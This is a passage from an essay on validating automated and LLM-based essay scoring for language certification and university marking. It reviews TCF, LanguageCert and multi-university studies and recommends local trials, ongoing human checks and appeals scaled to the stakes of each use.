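*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, on the Test de connaissance du français (TCF), is the most complete recent attempt to gather this evidence. People take the TCF for purposes such as French residence and citizenship and immigration to Canada. Candidates who took it on a computer in 2024 came from 88 countries. Two raters score every essay independently, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than one CEFR level.

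The researchers trained eight models on 27,683 essays that answered 852 questions. All eight were built on CamemBERT, a French-language model related to BERT, and seven also used measurements such as the number of errors and the variety of words. The researchers then tested the models on another 961 essays, each scored by 9 to 55 raters.

| | Same CEFR level as the reference | QWK |
|---|---|---|
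| **Main collection, two raters per essay** | | |
| Best model | 60% | 0.89 |
| Human raters | 75% | 0.91 |
| **Test collection, at least nine raters per essay** | | |
| Best model | 67% | 0.92 |
| Two raters picked at random | 59% and 65% | 0.88 and 0.89 |

When a large panel set the reference level, the best model did slightly better than an individual rater. The raters seem clearly better than the machine on the main collection, but the reference level there came largely from their own scores, so they were partly agreeing with themselves. A test body that had collected only two scores per essay would have wrongly concluded that the raters were better.

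The model also passed the three fairness tests that Huang and Wilson applied to English learners in American schools. The researchers found no overall bias in either collection by gender, task or the language that candidates mainly used. Small biases appeared only among essays on which the two raters were two levels apart. The better test collection has 961 essays from candidates who speak many languages, so a small bias against one group could have gone undetected.

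Individual essays revealed faults that these statistics did not show. One candidate had systematically typed "è" in place of "e". A French reader would have understood the text easily, but the system badly misjudged it. The researchers suggest that the keyboard or an undiagnosed eye condition could have caused the substitution. In other cases, raters gave essays a B1 for fluency and sentence structure, but the model gave them an A1 because of misspelt words.

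The case for letting the machine decide alone should show that its levels relate to other evidence of ability as well as human levels do. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no other scores for the candidates. They also didn't count how many people would have gained or lost the level they needed for a visa.

France Éducation international, which runs the TCF and employed one of the researchers, uses its scoring engine together with human raters. The researchers say this is necessary because the model can't spot off-topic answers as people can, and because the test's questions change constantly. I think the results support this. A model that beats one rater on ordinary essays is good enough to use alongside a rater, but it could still score a rare essay completely wrong, and that error could keep someone from getting a residence permit.

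### A company validating its own system

LanguageCert's validation programme is an example of a test provider doing the same work for its own product. The first phase, which the company published in December 2025, covers 2,394 people who took its academic writing test. Each wrote two texts, which the system and LanguageCert's examiners marked out of 32.

Before the analysis, the company set targets, including a correlation above 0.80 and serious disagreements on fewer than 10 per cent of texts. The correlation was 0.87 for both tasks. The standardised mean difference was about −0.07 on one task and −0.06 on the other, well within the limit. Agreement was weakest on organisation and coherence, at about 0.75.

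The machine and human scores differed enough to require a chief examiner on about 1.5 per cent of texts, compared with roughly 10 per cent when two examiners mark the same text. LanguageCert acknowledges that this comparison favours the machine. The human score was the final one, after two examiners had marked the text and a chief examiner had settled any serious disagreement. Any competent marker should match such a score more often than a single examiner's.

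The averages also don't show that the machine never used the top of the scale. Examiners gave some texts the full 32, but the machine never gave more than 28 on the first task or 27 on the second. A writer who deserved 32 would have lost at least four points. LanguageCert also doesn't state whether the system had trained on any of the 2,394 people's texts. If it had, it would look more accurate than it is.

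In phase 2, several examiners will mark the same texts independently, and phase 3 will examine fairness between groups. I would have put phase 2 first, because it will show how much good examiners differ and therefore what the machine should achieve. LanguageCert has a commercial interest in a favourable result, so a fully independent study of the same texts would be more useful than a fourth phase. Still, the company has published which conclusions its first phase can't support, and universities can use that to ask about the rest.

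### Why evidence from elsewhere isn't enough

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a school could rely on a good published study instead of running its own. Three LLMs marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, working from instructions alone, and the researchers compared their marks with the official ones. The table gives the QWK for the 608 assignments that the researchers hadn't used to choose the instructions.

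| University | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.609 | 0.493 | 0.484 |
| Nottingham | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.378 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.282 | 0.334 | 0.318 |

A university relying only on the Cambridge results would have chosen GPT-5.4, which was the weakest of the three models at the other two universities. Averaging the models' marks didn't reliably help, because all three made similar mistakes. They erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19 per cent if the errors were independent.

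The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions, varying the detail in the rubric, the information about typical marks and the scoring method. Each model did best with a different version. Including the university's full rubric made Gemini's marks less accurate by 1.26 points out of 100 on average and didn't help the other two models.

The mix of strong and weak students explained only 12 per cent of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the markers' local habits. The study can't separate these, because each assignment had only one official mark. If Manchester Metropolitan's marking was less consistent, any machine would have agreed with it less.

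The results still matter, even though the students weren't specifically second-language writers and the providers have since released newer models. A language school with different tasks, learners and raters has even less reason to assume that a figure from TOEFL essays applies to it. Corsi and colleagues conclude that a validation done elsewhere "licenses nothing locally". I would be a little less strict, since a system that fails everywhere else isn't worth a local trial, but a pass elsewhere only justifies starting one.

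### Testing and running a system locally

The school first has to fix every part of the version it is testing: the model, the instructions, the rubric, the settings and any formula that converts the model's output into a mark. A hosted chatbot is hard to keep unchanged because its provider can change or withdraw it, and Sunkavalli found that each of five updates changed how harshly a model marked. An open-weight model like Gayed's is easier, since the school can keep its own copy. LanguageCert retrained its system with newer texts, and its published results apply only to the second version.

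The trial should then run alongside ordinary marking for at least one full exam session. Two people mark each essay without seeing the machine's score, the learner gets the human mark, and the school compares the scores afterwards. The school should write down what the machine must achieve to pass before it looks at the results, or it may be tempted to lower the requirements.

A few dozen essays are too few to justify letting the machine decide alone. With the 50 essays in Rangel and Davalos's test of Claude Fable 5.1, the QWK was uncertain by about 0.13 either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of essays, so narrowing it to 0.05 would take about 340. For the same precision in each of five language groups, the school would need about 1,700.

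The school should also choose its instructions on one set of essays and test them on another. Corsi and colleagues used a fifth of their assignments to choose instructions and the rest to test them. When they looked for the best instructions at each university separately, with 27 to 87 assignments each, the results seemed to depend partly on chance. If a teacher tries ten sets of instructions on 30 essays and reports the best result, those instructions will probably do worse on the next class's essays.

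After launch, people need to keep marking a random sample of essays without seeing the machine's scores, and rescore a fixed set whenever the system changes. The programme also needs a rule for when to return to human marking. Suppose people mark 200 random essays in each session, and the gaps between their scores and the machine's have a standard deviation 0.7 times that of the human scores. The average gap is then uncertain by about 0.10 human-score standard deviations. The programme could investigate any average gap above 0.10 and stop using the machine above 0.20, which chance alone would almost never produce. It should apply the same rule to each language group, combining several sessions if the groups are small.

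Averages won't catch every fault, so one unexplained error of several points should also trigger an investigation. In Massachusetts, three odd scores in one town led to the discovery of about 1,400 faulty ones. The programme should finish these checks before it releases the results, since a learner can't easily recover an offer that has lapsed.

A rule for stopping machine scoring works only if trained raters are available to take over. A testing company that has let its raters go can't rehire and retrain them in the week the machine fails. The company therefore has to keep a reserve of raters and give them enough regular work to stay accurate, which uses up some of the money that automation saves.

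Finally, a learner needs a way to have a person read her essay. The reader shouldn't see the machine's score, the learner shouldn't have to risk money she can't afford to lose, and the answer has to arrive before her deadline. If the appeal succeeds, the programme should look for other essays that were misscored in the same way, because most of the learners affected won't have appealed.

### Matching the evidence to the use

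For years, ETS used e-rater together with human ratings in high-stakes tests such as the GRE and the TOEFL, and for low-stakes use built it into Criterion, an online writing practice service. The table below divides uses more finely, by how much a learner can lose, how easily someone can reverse the decision, and whether anyone is likely to notice a mistake. The rows are my judgement. A programme with unusually strong evidence could reasonably ask for fewer human checks in the middle rows, but I wouldn't relax the last two based on any study published so far.

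| Use | Evidence before the machine's score counts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Published agreement figures for similar learners and tasks | None for each essay, but a clear statement that the score is an estimate and a way to report odd results |
| Draft marks in class | The same, plus a comparison with the teacher's own marks each term | The teacher marks a random sample first and decides every mark that goes on record |
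| Class placement | Agreement on unseen questions, results by first language, and a local trial | People read a random sample and the essays near each cut score, and teachers can move learners in the first weeks |
| Leaving English support at school | All seven steps, with separate results for learners at each score level | People read the essays on both sides of the cut score, and the school also considers teachers' evidence and other tests |
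| Graduation | All seven steps, with a count of wrong decisions compared with human marking | A person reads every essay that could cause a failure and a random sample of the rest, and appeals are free |
| University admission | All seven steps, a comparison with students' later writing, and published results by first language | A trained rater scores every essay independently, and another settles large differences |
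| Visas, citizenship and professional licences | The same, from researchers independent of the company, repeated for each new version | The same, with a fast appeal to a new rater and no final refusal on a machine's score alone |
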